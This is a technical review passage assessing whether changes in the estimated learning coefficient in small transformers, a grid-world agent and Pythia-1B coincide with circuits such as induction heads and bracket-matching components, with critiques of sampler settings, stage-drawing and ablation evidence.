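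Before looking at the curve, researchers should also decide how to identify a transition. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their stage boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the choice between linear and logarithmic training time, and the tolerance for calling a slope flat. Researchers also need to date the mechanism separately, which they can do by ablating the candidate component at each checkpoint and recording when the predictions begin to depend on it. The change in λ̂ should match that date more closely than it matches changes in weight norm, confidence or learning rate.

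## Whether changes in degeneracy coincide with new structure

If a change in λ̂ remains after controlling for weight scale, evaluation data and sampler settings, researchers must still check whether the network formed new structure at the same time. The most detailed evidence comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who estimated λ̂ throughout the training of two small transformers and then looked for changes in what each network computed.

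Their wording has become more cautious. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, was titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. In a 2024 workshop paper on the language model alone, Wang and colleagues wrote of the "crucial role" of loss landscape geometry. A 2025 revision was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and the final version replaced "Drives" with "and". Hoogland and colleagues now describe their results as suggestive evidence of a link and call for further work to establish a causal one.

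### The two networks and their stages

The language model has 3,355,016 parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens of text. The regression model has 51,717 parameters and two layers of four heads each, and it trained for 500,000 steps. Like Carroll and colleagues' networks, it learns to infer the weights that link y to x from the earlier pairs in a sequence. Each sequence has new weights and eight pairs, and each x has four entries.

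To divide each run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to λ̂ and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero, at a peak, a trough or a level stretch in the middle of a rise. Because the slope may not reach exactly zero on a level stretch, they also placed a boundary where its magnitude reached a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. Within each stage, λ̂ therefore moves in one direction. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the first version of the paper, interprets the boundaries as milestones at which some structure or behaviour has finished forming.

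| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
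| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the weights from the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Layer-normalisation weights before the output collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

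The clearest match in the language model comes at step 900. Around then, the model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training text, within 0.3 nats (units of natural logarithm) of the best possible score. Setting the positional embedding to zero made almost no difference to the loss before that point but raised it afterwards, which shows that the model had begun to use token order. Its predictions of common three- and four-token sequences also began to improve faster than its other predictions.

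These three observations largely reflect one event, because a model that starts using tokens before the current one needs positional information and stops imitating token-pair frequencies. They still match the change in degeneracy well. They may also help with the problem that the network is not at a critical point of the loss at these boundaries. The companion post acknowledges "a slight sleight of hand" here and offers the working hypothesis that the network is at a critical point for some subset of the data. A model that has just finished learning token pairs would fit that hypothesis.

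The induction circuit formed over the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. It needs a previous-token head in the first layer, which records what came before each token, and an induction head in the second layer, which uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the preceding token during both stages, and two second-layer heads began to attend to the right earlier token in LM4. Over the same period, the model improved at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, a sign that it was using the longer context.

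In the regression model, the first boundary comes at about the point where the network predicts zero for everything. This is the best guess for a network that ignores the earlier pairs, because the regression weights average zero across sequences. The network then learns to use those pairs. During LR3 and LR4, it keeps improving slightly on typical sequences but gets worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The boundaries at the end of LR1 and LR2 are also clearly visible in the loss, so only the later two are visible in λ̂ but not in the loss.

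### Changes that appear on only one side

Stages and new structures don't correspond exactly in these networks, because some stages contain no new structure and some new structures have no stage of their own.

LM5 covers two-thirds of the language model's training run. The loss fell by 0.34, almost as much as in LM4, so the model must have learned something. Yet λ̂ rose by less than 2, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in structure or behaviour. In three of five training runs with different seeds, their rule for identifying stages divided this period further, but they draw no conclusions from that because estimates late in training are noisy. In LR5, λ̂ rose by 3.56, which is less than the standard deviation of 4.2 between estimates with different sampler seeds. The companion post labels both periods "final convergence", which describes when they occur without identifying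 a mechanism.

Some structure also forms without a stage of its own. Hoogland and colleagues measured K-composition, a score calculated from the weights of two heads. It is high if the later head computes where to attend by reading from the directions in which the earlier head writes. The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads around step 900, near the start of LM2, but their attention patterns changed only after step 8,500. The induction circuit therefore seems to have begun forming thousands of steps before it measurably affected attention or outputs.

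λ̂ was rising throughout LM2, so it may well have responded to this composition. But the model was also learning to use positions and common sequences in that stage, and a single curve can't separate the three. A high composition score doesn't establish that the later head uses the connection, either. Someone would have to cut the connection and measure the effect.

The regression model also changed in several ways within a single stage, LR2. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, its predictions for inputs of unusual size shrank rapidly. It then recovered on moderately large inputs until about step 23,000. Around then it stopped getting better at using the later pairs in a sequence, although it continued to improve on the early ones. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues changed direction at about step 20,000, close to the turning point near step 23,000, where λ̂ has no boundary. Hoogland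 and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce separate plateaus. This is a reasonable limit on the method, but it makes it hard to say in advance which changes λ̂ should detect.

On the available evidence, λ̂ reproducibly has a boundary at step 900, but it doesn't consistently rise or fall beforehand. A one-layer language model reached the same milestones as the two-layer model at that step, and λ̂ had a boundary there too. But λ̂ had been falling since step 400 in the one-layer model, and rising up to the boundary in the two-layer model. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why. They also used a stronger localisation for the smaller model, which makes the curves harder to compare.

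### Stages in which λ̂ falls

The companion post distinguishes type A transitions, in which λ̂ rises and new structure forms, from type B transitions, in which λ̂ falls and the network compresses existing structure. LM3 doesn't fit this scheme, because λ̂ fell while the previous-token heads were forming. The fall was small, but the stage appeared in all five runs. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, and the post says that the stage "remains mysterious". They also see a resemblance to the fall in the one-layer model, since both came shortly before a bump in the loss. If the two falls have a common cause, it isn't the two-layer induction circuit, which a one-layer model can't form.

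The regression model offers a more concrete candidate. At each position in the sequence, it keeps a running vector of 64 numbers. Before a later layer uses this vector, layer normalisation rescales it to a standard size, multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight and adds a trained bias. During LR3 and LR4, many of the weights in the last normalisation layer went to zero, along with the output weights for the same coordinates, so the network ended up computing its prediction from a handful of the 64 coordinates. Weights in earlier normalisation layers then went to zero too, most noticeably in the one before the first attention block.

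Other parts of the network became simpler too. The embedding that turns inputs into vectors started with five substantial dimensions, and one of them faded from the end of LR2 onward. Several attention heads settled into fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous token, the previous x or the previous y, whatever its value. Training used no weight decay or other explicit penalty that would favor these changes.

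Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in λ̂, because weights that feed into a closed coordinate no longer affect the output. By their count, if one linear map loses a dimension, the next map has one irrelevant weight for each of its outputs, and λ should fall by 1/2 for each such weight.

That count can overestimate the fall in λ. In the smallest case, the output depends on a normalisation weight g multiplied by an output weight u. If the correct product is 1, the loss (ug − 1)² has λ = 1/2. If the correct product is 0 and both weights have collapsed to zero, the loss is u²g², which also has λ = 1/2. The count would give a fall of 1/2 because it holds g fixed at zero, whereas a learner can move both weights. For the product of two 2 × 2 matrices, going from an invertible correct answer to a zero one lowers λ by at most 1/2, from 2 to 3/2, but the count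 would give a fall of 2.

Collapse can cause a large fall in the estimate λ̂ even if the coefficient λ falls much less or not at all. With the regression model's sampler settings, nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, the pair (u, g) contributes about 0.48 to λ̂ when both weights are 1 and about 0.13 when both are 0. The conjecture about λ̂ remains plausible, but the measured fall is not a good guide to how much exact degeneracy the network gained.

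Whether the collapse counts as new structure depends partly on how we define "structure", but ablation could settle much of the question. If removing a coordinate raised the loss before LR3 but had no effect afterwards, the network would have stopped using that component, which is a change of mechanism even though no new computation has appeared. Most of the evidence suggests this kind of disuse, because weights vanish, the loss hardly changes, and the network does roughly the same task with fewer parts. The heads that settled into fixed patterns are better candidates for new structure, since each seems to have acquired a specialised role. The poorer results on large inputs also show that the network's function changed, though mostly on data that rarely reaches the sampler.

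It is also unclear whether greater degeneracy caused the collapse. At equal loss, the formula gives the solution with lower λ a lower free energy, but this may not explain why the network moved, because, as Hoogland and colleagues point out, an ideal Bayesian learner would not have concentrated on the more complex solution in the first place. They add that their argument holds exactly only if the collapse is complete, and that other causes may have contributed to the fall in λ̂. For example, the learning rate was rising until step 250,000, which may have lowered λ̂ on its own.

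### Two meanings of "must correspond"

Hoogland and colleagues write that it is natural for a change in internal structure to show up as a change in complexity. The stronger claim, that the two must correspond, may or may not be true depending on what counts as structure.

If researchers define structure by geometry, two checkpoints have the same structure when the loss has the same local shape around them. A change in λ is then a change in structure by definition. If the fall in λ̂ during LM3 reflects a real change in shape, LM3 would be a structural change even if nobody found a circuit to go with it. Hoogland and colleagues come close to this usage when they describe falling stages as "corresponding to a simplification of the computational structure of the model", though they add that the mechanistic nature of the simplification is not fully clear. The definition is legitimate, but identifying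 a structural change in this sense doesn't explain what an attention head does.

If structure means a circuit that researchers have confirmed by intervention, the claim is empirical, and "must" is too strong. In the earlier network that adds the outputs of two components, training could move the computation from one to the other without changing λ. Rescaling two layers can change λ̂ without changing the mechanism. Case studies are needed to find out how often either happens in a trained transformer, since these examples don't show that.

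By this standard, the two case studies provide less evidence than the table may suggest. Hoogland and colleagues ablated the language model's positional embedding, but they measured its heads through weights and attention patterns and relied on earlier work for evidence of induction heads' causal role. The evidence for the collapse in the regression model comes from similar observations. The studies therefore show that λ̂ changes along with signs of structure, and researchers have good independent reason to trust some of those signs.

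If an argument uses both definitions at once, no result can count against the claimed correspondence. Finding a circuit confirms it, and if nobody finds one, the change in λ̂ itself counts as evidence of undiscovered structure. Under the definition based on interventions, the periods LM5 and LR5 do not yet have a confirmed match.

### Matches found after the stages were drawn

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries with a rule and then looked for developments to match. The stages cover the whole run, so any development must fall inside one of them. The formation of the induction heads during LM4 is therefore evidence of a correspondence only if they began or finished forming near a boundary.

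Some milestones will also match boundaries by chance. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to fall anywhere between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale, and counts as a match if it is within a factor of 1.2 of one of the language model's four boundaries. A random milestone would match about 22 per cent of the time, and someone who checked ten unrelated milestones would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one match. The match at step 900 deserves more weight than the others because a random milestone would match that boundary only about 6 per cent of the time, and because the match recurred in the one-layer model.

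The first version of the paper included a partly independent check. The researchers recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, reduced them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. They could interpret two of these turns in the language model. One corresponded to completing a word, so that the next token should start with a space, and the other to induction. This method doesn't use λ̂, so agreement between the two is more informative. But the companion post warns that even a random walk can produce similarly shaped curves, and the researchers removed this material from the later version.

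In a blind test, one team would use ablation to date when structures formed, without seeing λ̂, and another would draw boundaries from λ̂ without knowing the first team's results. They would agree beforehand on what counts as a match and use networks that neither team had studied. If the boundaries were spaced as in the language model, at least four of five independent milestones would match by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Boundaries with no structure near them would have to count as errors, because otherwise the second team could succeed by drawing many boundaries.

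The test would also need to compare λ̂ with measurements that take less computation, such as the loss. Estimating λ̂ at every checkpoint of the two-layer language model took about 200 GPU-hours, while training the model took about six. Later runs needed much less computation because they used fewer sampling chains. Even so, estimating λ̂ would be worth the extra computation only if it revealed milestones that were not visible in the loss curve.

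Such a test could establish that λ̂ predicts when structure forms. To show that one causes the other, researchers would have to intervene, for example by changing the data so that a particular circuit forms later and checking whether the boundary in λ̂ moves with it. If it moved, that would be evidence that the circuit affects the geometry. To support the claim in the paper's earlier title, that degeneracy drives development, they would have to change the geometry without changing the data or the learning task.

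### Staged reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues come closer to a blind test with their agent that learns to reach a goal on a grid. They defined its stages of behaviour without using λ̂. The grid has 121 open cells, which gives 14,520 combinations of agent and goal positions, few enough to calculate exactly what the agent would do in each. They described each stage as a region in the space of possible policies, and counted the agent as having reached a stage when its policy's distance from that region was at most 15 per cent of the maximum. They also predicted from the theory that λ̂ should rise whenever regret suddenly falls.

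λ̂ rose across 25 training runs, and its averages on the three plateaus were far apart. Weight growth can't explain these steps, because the norm of the weights increased steadily from about 70 to 77. λ̂ was also not a linear function of regret. In the 23 runs that went through all three stages, the change in λ̂ per unit of regret differed between the two transitions by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.0001). But λ̂ could still be a nonlinear function of regret, in which case it would add no information beyond regret.

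A different measurement addresses that possibility better. The researchers estimated λ̂ using only situations in which the goal is in the top-left corner. In these situations, an agent that always heads for that corner behaves perfectly, and so does an agent that heads for the goal wherever it is, so regret is zero in both stages. λ̂ still often spiked or changed slope at the transition. These estimates were much noisier than those on the full range of situations, but in a case like this a geometric measure could reveal something that performance on the same data does not.

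The stages describe the agent's behavior, and Elliott and colleagues did not identify the circuits behind them. They attribute the decline of λ̂ during the last stage to the network settling into simpler representations of the same policy. That may be correct, but as with LR3 and LR4, testing it would require examining the representations. They also chose the training settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions.

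The same environment would suit a test of timing, because when the first transition occurs depends predictably on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. According to the researchers' fitted formula, lowering the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.97 should move that transition from about step 990 to step 740. If the rise in λ̂ came earlier by the same amount, training time alone could not explain it.

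### A structure that becomes useful gradually

All these comparisons treat a structure as forming at a particular time. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) follows a structure whose importance grew over time. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. It came to represent this count as a position along a curve in its activations.

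Early in training, removing the part of the activation space that holds the count had no effect. As the curve took shape, the same ablation raised the loss by larger amounts and made the model less likely to predict line breaks. This is direct evidence that the network had come to depend on the structure, which a change in weights or attention patterns alone would not establish.

Chaudhari also connects the transition to the loss landscape. While the curve was forming, the attention weights changed in only a few independent directions, and the loss briefly had a direction of negative curvature. Both are signs of a network leaving a saddle, but neither is an estimate of the learning coefficient, and a network can leave a saddle without a matching change in λ̂. Smaller initial weights slowed the transition, so researchers can shift the timing here too.

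For a structure like this, a comparison with stage boundaries would throw away most of the information. It would be better to plot the damage from ablation next to λ̂ and see whether the two rise together, over many runs and at different initial weight scales. The negative curvature makes this harder because it lets the sampler reach lower losses, which can reduce the estimate while the structure is forming.

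## Whether geometry shows which component does what

A curve of λ̂ for the whole network may closely match when a change happened, but it doesn't show which attention head changed. Researchers therefore also estimate the geometry around individual components. Checking these estimates is harder because it requires an independent account of what each component does. Ji and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between such estimates and components' functions, in a language model with about a billion parameters, and found a real but loose correspondence. Much of the earlier evidence comes from a network about 300 times smaller.

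### Refined learning coefficients

The refined LLC is the LLC of one component, with all other parameters fixed at their trained values, so the sampler used to estimate it moves only that component's weights. Researchers can compute the loss on the training data or on any other distribution, such as computer code alone.

Wang and colleagues did this for the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They needed labels for its 16 heads that were independent of λ̂, so they replaced each head's output with its average, collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and checked which kind of pattern each prediction involved. They identified previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and multigram heads, which store common token sequences.

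They then grouped the heads by the shape of their refined LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the types. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random split of the second layer's eight heads into groups of six and two would match the types one time in 28, and a random split of the first layer's heads into groups of five, two and one would do so one time in 168. In each layer, the number of sequences a head had memorised accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in its final refined LLC, and heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had low values.

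Comparing values across datasets gave more specific information. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that multigram heads would have lower values on computer code than on general text, and that induction heads would have higher ones, because code often repeats names and syntax. The two induction heads had almost equal values on general text but different values on code, which suggested that one of them had specialised. Ablation supported this, because removing that head harmed the model's predictions most on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

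Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a circuit they had not known about. They generated text with a one-layer model, which can predict only simple sequences, and estimated each head's LLC on that text. From the middle of training, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads fell, although ablation still showed those heads contributing to multigram prediction. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting away from simple sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer. To test this, they ablated the first-layer heads only in the input to a second-layer head that matches brackets. With this ablation, the loss on nested brackets began to rise at about the point in training they had predicted.

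In these cases researchers drew a hypothesis from the geometry and tested it with an intervention. But they may not have needed singular learning theory. When Wang and colleagues restricted the trace of the Hessian to single heads, it also separated groups of heads and detected some of the stage boundaries. They consider the refined LLC the better measure, but part of the match between geometry and function evidently comes from ordinary curvature.

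### Susceptibilities

To compute a refined LLC on code, someone has to think of trying code. Susceptibilities compare a component's effect on every token. For each sampled setting of a component's weights, one records the rise in the overall loss L and the loss ℓ on one token in its context. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

where the covariance runs over the samples. It is negative when disturbing the component hurts this token more than it hurts the average token. Up to a small correction, it also gives the rate at which the sampled average of L would change if the token became more common.

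Suppose that, for a single weight w, the overall loss is ½aw² and the token's loss is ½bw². The covariance has the same sign as b − a, so the susceptibility compares the curvature of the loss on one token with the average curvature. This holds for an ordinary quadratic loss with no singularity.

Baker and colleagues calculated a susceptibility for each of the 16 heads on many tokens, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. *Patterning* describes the second-largest pattern as linking the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated sequence. More precisely, it contrasts those tokens with word endings, and the heads of the induction circuit with the rest of the model. The calculation used no labels for repeated text, but researchers recognised the pattern because they already knew about induction.

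Hitchcock and colleagues applied the same kind of covariance to a transformer that simulates colliding grains. One susceptibility changed sign as the network learned to resolve collisions, so the measure can also track how a capability develops outside language.

### Choosing data to change a structure

If χ describes how a change in the data alters these averages, one can solve the equation in reverse to find the change in the data that should produce a desired structure. *Patterning* tests this on the induction circuit. For a single pattern in the table, the solution is to give more or less weight to the tokens associated with it. The researchers multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each weight.

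With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated text more strongly. Models with a normal weight usually had one induction head, and those with a weight of 4 often had three. Susceptibilities for induction patterns rose sooner when the induction circuit formed sooner, and stayed about ten times smaller when it was suppressed.

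This intervention, of a kind the whole-model studies lacked, shows that the geometric signal depends on the circuit or on the data that produce it. It is weaker evidence that controlling induction requires geometry, because a simple search for repeated phrases would probably select many of the same tokens.

In the other experiment, transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data contained no badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as ")(", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts. Its accuracy on the missing strings shows which method it uses, because a network that only compares counts accepts them all and scores zero.

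The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for training strings that should affect λ̂ for one solution more than for the other. They added more strings of each kind to the training data and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More strings that are nested except for two extra closing parentheses | Raise λ̂ for nesting, so that training favours counting | 0.004 |
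| More strings with almost equal numbers of each parenthesis | Raise λ̂ for counting, so that training favours nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, and with the first dataset all 100 learned to count. λ̂ matched the explanation only with that dataset, where it rose for nesting networks and barely changed for counting ones. With the second dataset, λ̂ fell for both kinds, and most for nesting networks, although the susceptibilities implied that it would rise for counting networks. The difference in λ̂ between the two kinds still shifted in favour of nesting, and the free energy formula depends on that difference when the losses are equal.

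*Patterning* suggests that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. The definitions also allow another explanation. A susceptibility describes how the average of the old loss responds to new data, whereas *Patterning* checked the prediction by recomputing λ̂ with the new loss. The two quantities can move in opposite directions. For example, with one weight of curvature 1 and nβ = γ, λ̂ is 0.25. If new data raise the curvature to 1.1, the estimate rises to 0.262 on the new loss, but the same quantity falls to 0.238 on the old loss.

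The experiment is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities can help people choose training data than it is that differences in λ explain the outcome. The explanation based on λ also assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior, which *Patterning* acknowledges is a hypothesis.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues wanted to compare geometry with a mechanism that researchers had identified by other means. They chose Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 public checkpoints from its training run. Its 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each position in a text separately. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings with four kinds of bracket.

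The finished model ranks the right closing bracket above every other token only 59.5 per cent of the time. In most of its errors, it ranks an opening bracket first, which is usually a legal continuation. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

They found the circuit by ablating each component, then restoring components one by one to an ablated network until it recovered 80 per cent of its original score. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. Some encode the current token, others keep a record of the open brackets, and later ones look up the bracket that needs closing and convert it into a prediction. The record occupies 24 dimensions of the network's internal activity. Removing those dimensions from the components that write the record cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing 24 random dimensions left it at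 about 60 per cent. These experiments are strong evidence for the circuit, and they don't use the geometry of the loss.

### When the coefficient is half a rank

Ji and colleagues also prove a result connecting the two kinds of measurement. Let G(u) be the list of changes in the model's log-odds, over all the test inputs, when one component's parameters move by u. They use the self-divergence loss, which near u = 0 lies between two constant multiples of the squared length of G(u). The Jacobian of G, its matrix of first derivatives, has a rank ρ, the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the predictions. If this rank is the same everywhere near the trained parameters, then

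λ = ρ/2

The proof changes coordinates so that G returns the first ρ of them. The loss then behaves like a sum of ρ squares, and each square contributes 1/2 to λ.

The result can fail if the rank changes nearby. Suppose a network's output error is y + x², where x and y belong to different components. The squared error has λ = 1/2 when both can vary. If y is fixed at zero, the loss is x⁴, so the component containing x has λ = 1/4, although its Jacobian has rank 0 at x = 0 and rank 1 everywhere else.

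Even where λ = ρ/2 holds, λ doesn't measure how important a component is. If a component's output is sθ, with θ = 1 after training, λ is 1/2 for every positive s, but the effect of removing the component is proportional to s², which can be very small or very large.

For this reason, Ji and colleagues separated the estimate into parts. They moved a component's weights in random directions by a distance r, measured relative to the usual size of those weights, and averaged the rise in loss over the directions:

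average rise = Ar² + Br⁴ + smaller terms

A, called the Fisher trace, is half the trace of the Fisher matrix, so it adds up the curvature in every direction. B is the quartic coefficient, which shows whether the loss rises faster or more slowly than a parabola. The third measure counts constrained directions. It uses the quadratic formula for λ̂ at a high inverse temperature, where each direction with curvature well above a low threshold contributes about 1/2.

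For example, a component with one direction of curvature 9 has the same trace as one with nine directions of curvature 1, but the count is about 0.5 for the first and 4.5 for the second. If training triples the first component's output, its trace grows ninefold but its count stays the same.

### What matched the circuit

In the finished model, ranking the 144 components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.51 among heads alone and 0.80 among MLPs alone, so the larger size of MLPs does not fully explain it.

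For developmental interpretability, it matters more whether geometry and function change together. A component's ablation effect is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without that component. The table gives median correlations between changes in each measure and changes in ablation effects from one checkpoint to the next. All the correlations are adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and those in every row except the first are also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

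| Measure | Own ablation effect | Effect of another component chosen at random | Own effect, circuit only | Own effect, outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity to output scale | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | Not given | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The Fisher trace of a component has a correlation of 0.51 with the component's ablation effects, but little of that correlation is specific to the component. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effects with the median effects across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. The trace therefore mostly reflects components across the model becoming more or less influential together. It does contain some information about individual components, since the traces of 82 per cent of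 them matched their own ablation effects better than they matched a typical other component's.

A component's trace can also change when its own weights do not, because its curvature depends on the inputs it receives and on what later layers do with its output. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to separate these effects. They attributed only 21 per cent of the change in the trace to the component's own weights, 35 per cent to earlier parts of the network and 44 per cent to later ones. Late in training the trace rose in every component, although changes in the components' own weights would on average have lowered it. Someone who used a rising trace to locate a change could easily pick a head that had hardly changed.

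The count is more specific to each component, but it correlated with changes in ablation effects at only 0.09 inside the bracket circuit, where it would be most useful, compared with 0.47 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained. This resembles tripling the output of the one-direction component, which leaves the count unchanged. For the same reason, the exact coefficient λ would not reflect such growth.

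The best measure in the table is sensitivity to output scale, the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's whole output up or down. But ablation also scales the output, all the way to zero, so the correlation of 0.97 mainly shows that a small ablation predicts a complete one. Calculating this sensitivity requires neither sampling nor singular learning theory.

Geometry was more useful for identifying a component's role once interventions had found the relevant variables. Ji and colleagues took one late head, moved its weights at random and recorded how its output changed. They then applied only the part of that change lying in the three dimensions that distinguish the four closing brackets. This part produced 67 per cent as much divergence in the predictions as the full change, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for random subspaces of 94 dimensions. The head's geometry therefore reflects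 its role in choosing a bracket, but the researchers had to know about those three dimensions first to see this.

### Heads that share a job

The eight first-layer heads are a difficult case because they partly duplicate one another's work. The model's score is the average gap in log-odds between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads together lowered the score by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08.

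Ji and colleagues added up the eight Fisher traces and compared changes in the total with changes in the ablation effects. The correlation was 0.71 with the sum of the individual effects but only 0.03 with the joint effect. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the first is based on divergence and the second on the bracket score. When both are based on the bracket score, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlap. The total clearly failed to track the joint effect, but by the bracket score it did not track the individual effects well either.

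Letting all eight heads vary together gave little indication of how much they could replace one another. In theory, the joint estimate should be lower than the sum of the separate ones if the heads affect the same outputs, but in the finished model it was only 5.8 per cent lower. The joint estimate also followed a different course from the effect of ablating all eight heads together. It rose from 1.07 at step 8,000 to 1.80 at step 32,000 and 3.90 at the end, whereas the ablation effect rose from 1.38 to 2.80 and then fell to 1.56.

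### Natural text and the choice of units

The correlation between the estimated LLC and ablation in the finished model fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and among heads alone it was −0.18. The natural sample contained only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text. The sample size can't fully explain the drop, because the correlation on the same 177 brackets was 0.56 when they moved every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of scaling the movement to the size of the weights. This change also raised the correlation on the artificial strings to 0.86.

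This supports the correspondence but raises a problem for the estimate. The exact refined LLC doesn't depend on the units used to measure the weights, but the components ranked differently under the two choices of units, with a correlation of 0.72 between the rankings on the artificial strings. The weights also moved by different overall amounts under the two choices. Although Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee the values of their refined LLCs, they have some confidence in the order, but in Pythia-1B the estimated order also depends on the researcher's choice of units.

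All these results come from one training run of one model, on a task that it learned gradually and only partly. Repeating the main measurements on new strings gave similar results, so the choice of strings doesn't explain them. But neighbouring checkpoints are not independent experiments, and components in the same network influence one another. The match might be sharper for a task that a model learns suddenly and worse for a skill without a known algorithm. The study also can't show whether geometry would have led anyone to the bracket circuit, because the researchers started from it.

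### How far the sampler moves the weights

Most published estimates for components use SGLD, whose added noise can move the weights far. Ji and colleagues tested it with settings from the standard software, γ = 100 and nβ = 636, for 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵. Over such a run, the noise alone moves a weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, about three times the typical size of the weights. With steps ten times larger, the weights moved by nearly seven times their typical size.

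None of the 48 sampling runs at either step size ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. At the smaller step size, most of the estimates were negative because the sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test strings. In a separate survey with a much weaker pull, sampling over the whole finished model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary would give 10.83, so the model kept very little of what it had learned.

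Preventing this would require a γ of about 700,000, a pull so strong that the loss would have almost no influence on the sampler. For their main results, Ji and colleagues therefore used small random perturbations and calculated the curvature directly.

Earlier estimates for components of Pythia models may have the same problem, since those models are similar and the standard settings are common. The result is less informative about the much smaller network that Wang and colleagues studied, which Ji and colleagues did not test. If the sampler also moved that network's weights this far, the refined LLCs measure how much scrambling a head's weights raises the loss. This kind of random ablation could still separate heads by function, but it wouldn't describe the geometry close to the trained parameters.

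Estimates of this sort can still be useful. In Pythia-1B, they correlated at 0.46, after adjustments, with how well the distance to the last unmatched bracket could be read from the model's activations. None of the local measures tracked this. From one checkpoint to the next, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates can't be used to tell when the representation changed. Researchers who publish a component's λ̂ could make it easier to interpret by also reporting how far the sampler moved the weights and how much the predictions changed.

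### What singular theory adds to Fisher information

The Fisher matrix accounts for almost all of these estimates inside the region where predictions hold steady. In the finished model, the sampled LLC estimates ranked components in nearly the same order as the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. When Ji and colleagues raised the inverse temperature to count constrained directions, the quartic term typically changed the estimate by about 0.03 per cent. At larger distances the loss departed from a parabola, by as much as 44 per cent in one early MLP, but mostly where the predictions no longer held steady.

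The count also never levelled off, so there is no plateau to read as λ or as half the rank. Each tenfold rise in the inverse temperature multiplied the count by about four, because smaller and smaller curvatures passed the threshold, and it grew even faster over the highest temperatures tested. This growth is what we would expect from Vaintrob's account of slowly shrinking curvatures. Although the formula λ = ρ/2 is correct, researchers therefore can't use it to predict the value of a practical estimate.

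Ji and colleagues had modest success with a measure that goes beyond the Fisher matrix. For 43 pairs of circuit components, they measured how much scaling both outputs together changed the network's predictions in ways that scaling either one alone could not. Over training, after adjusting for the Fisher matrix, this measure correlated at about 0.15 with the interaction they found when they ablated both components, compared with about 0.05 for other pairs. But the measure comes from second derivatives of the network's predictions, so it doesn't require a learning coefficient either.

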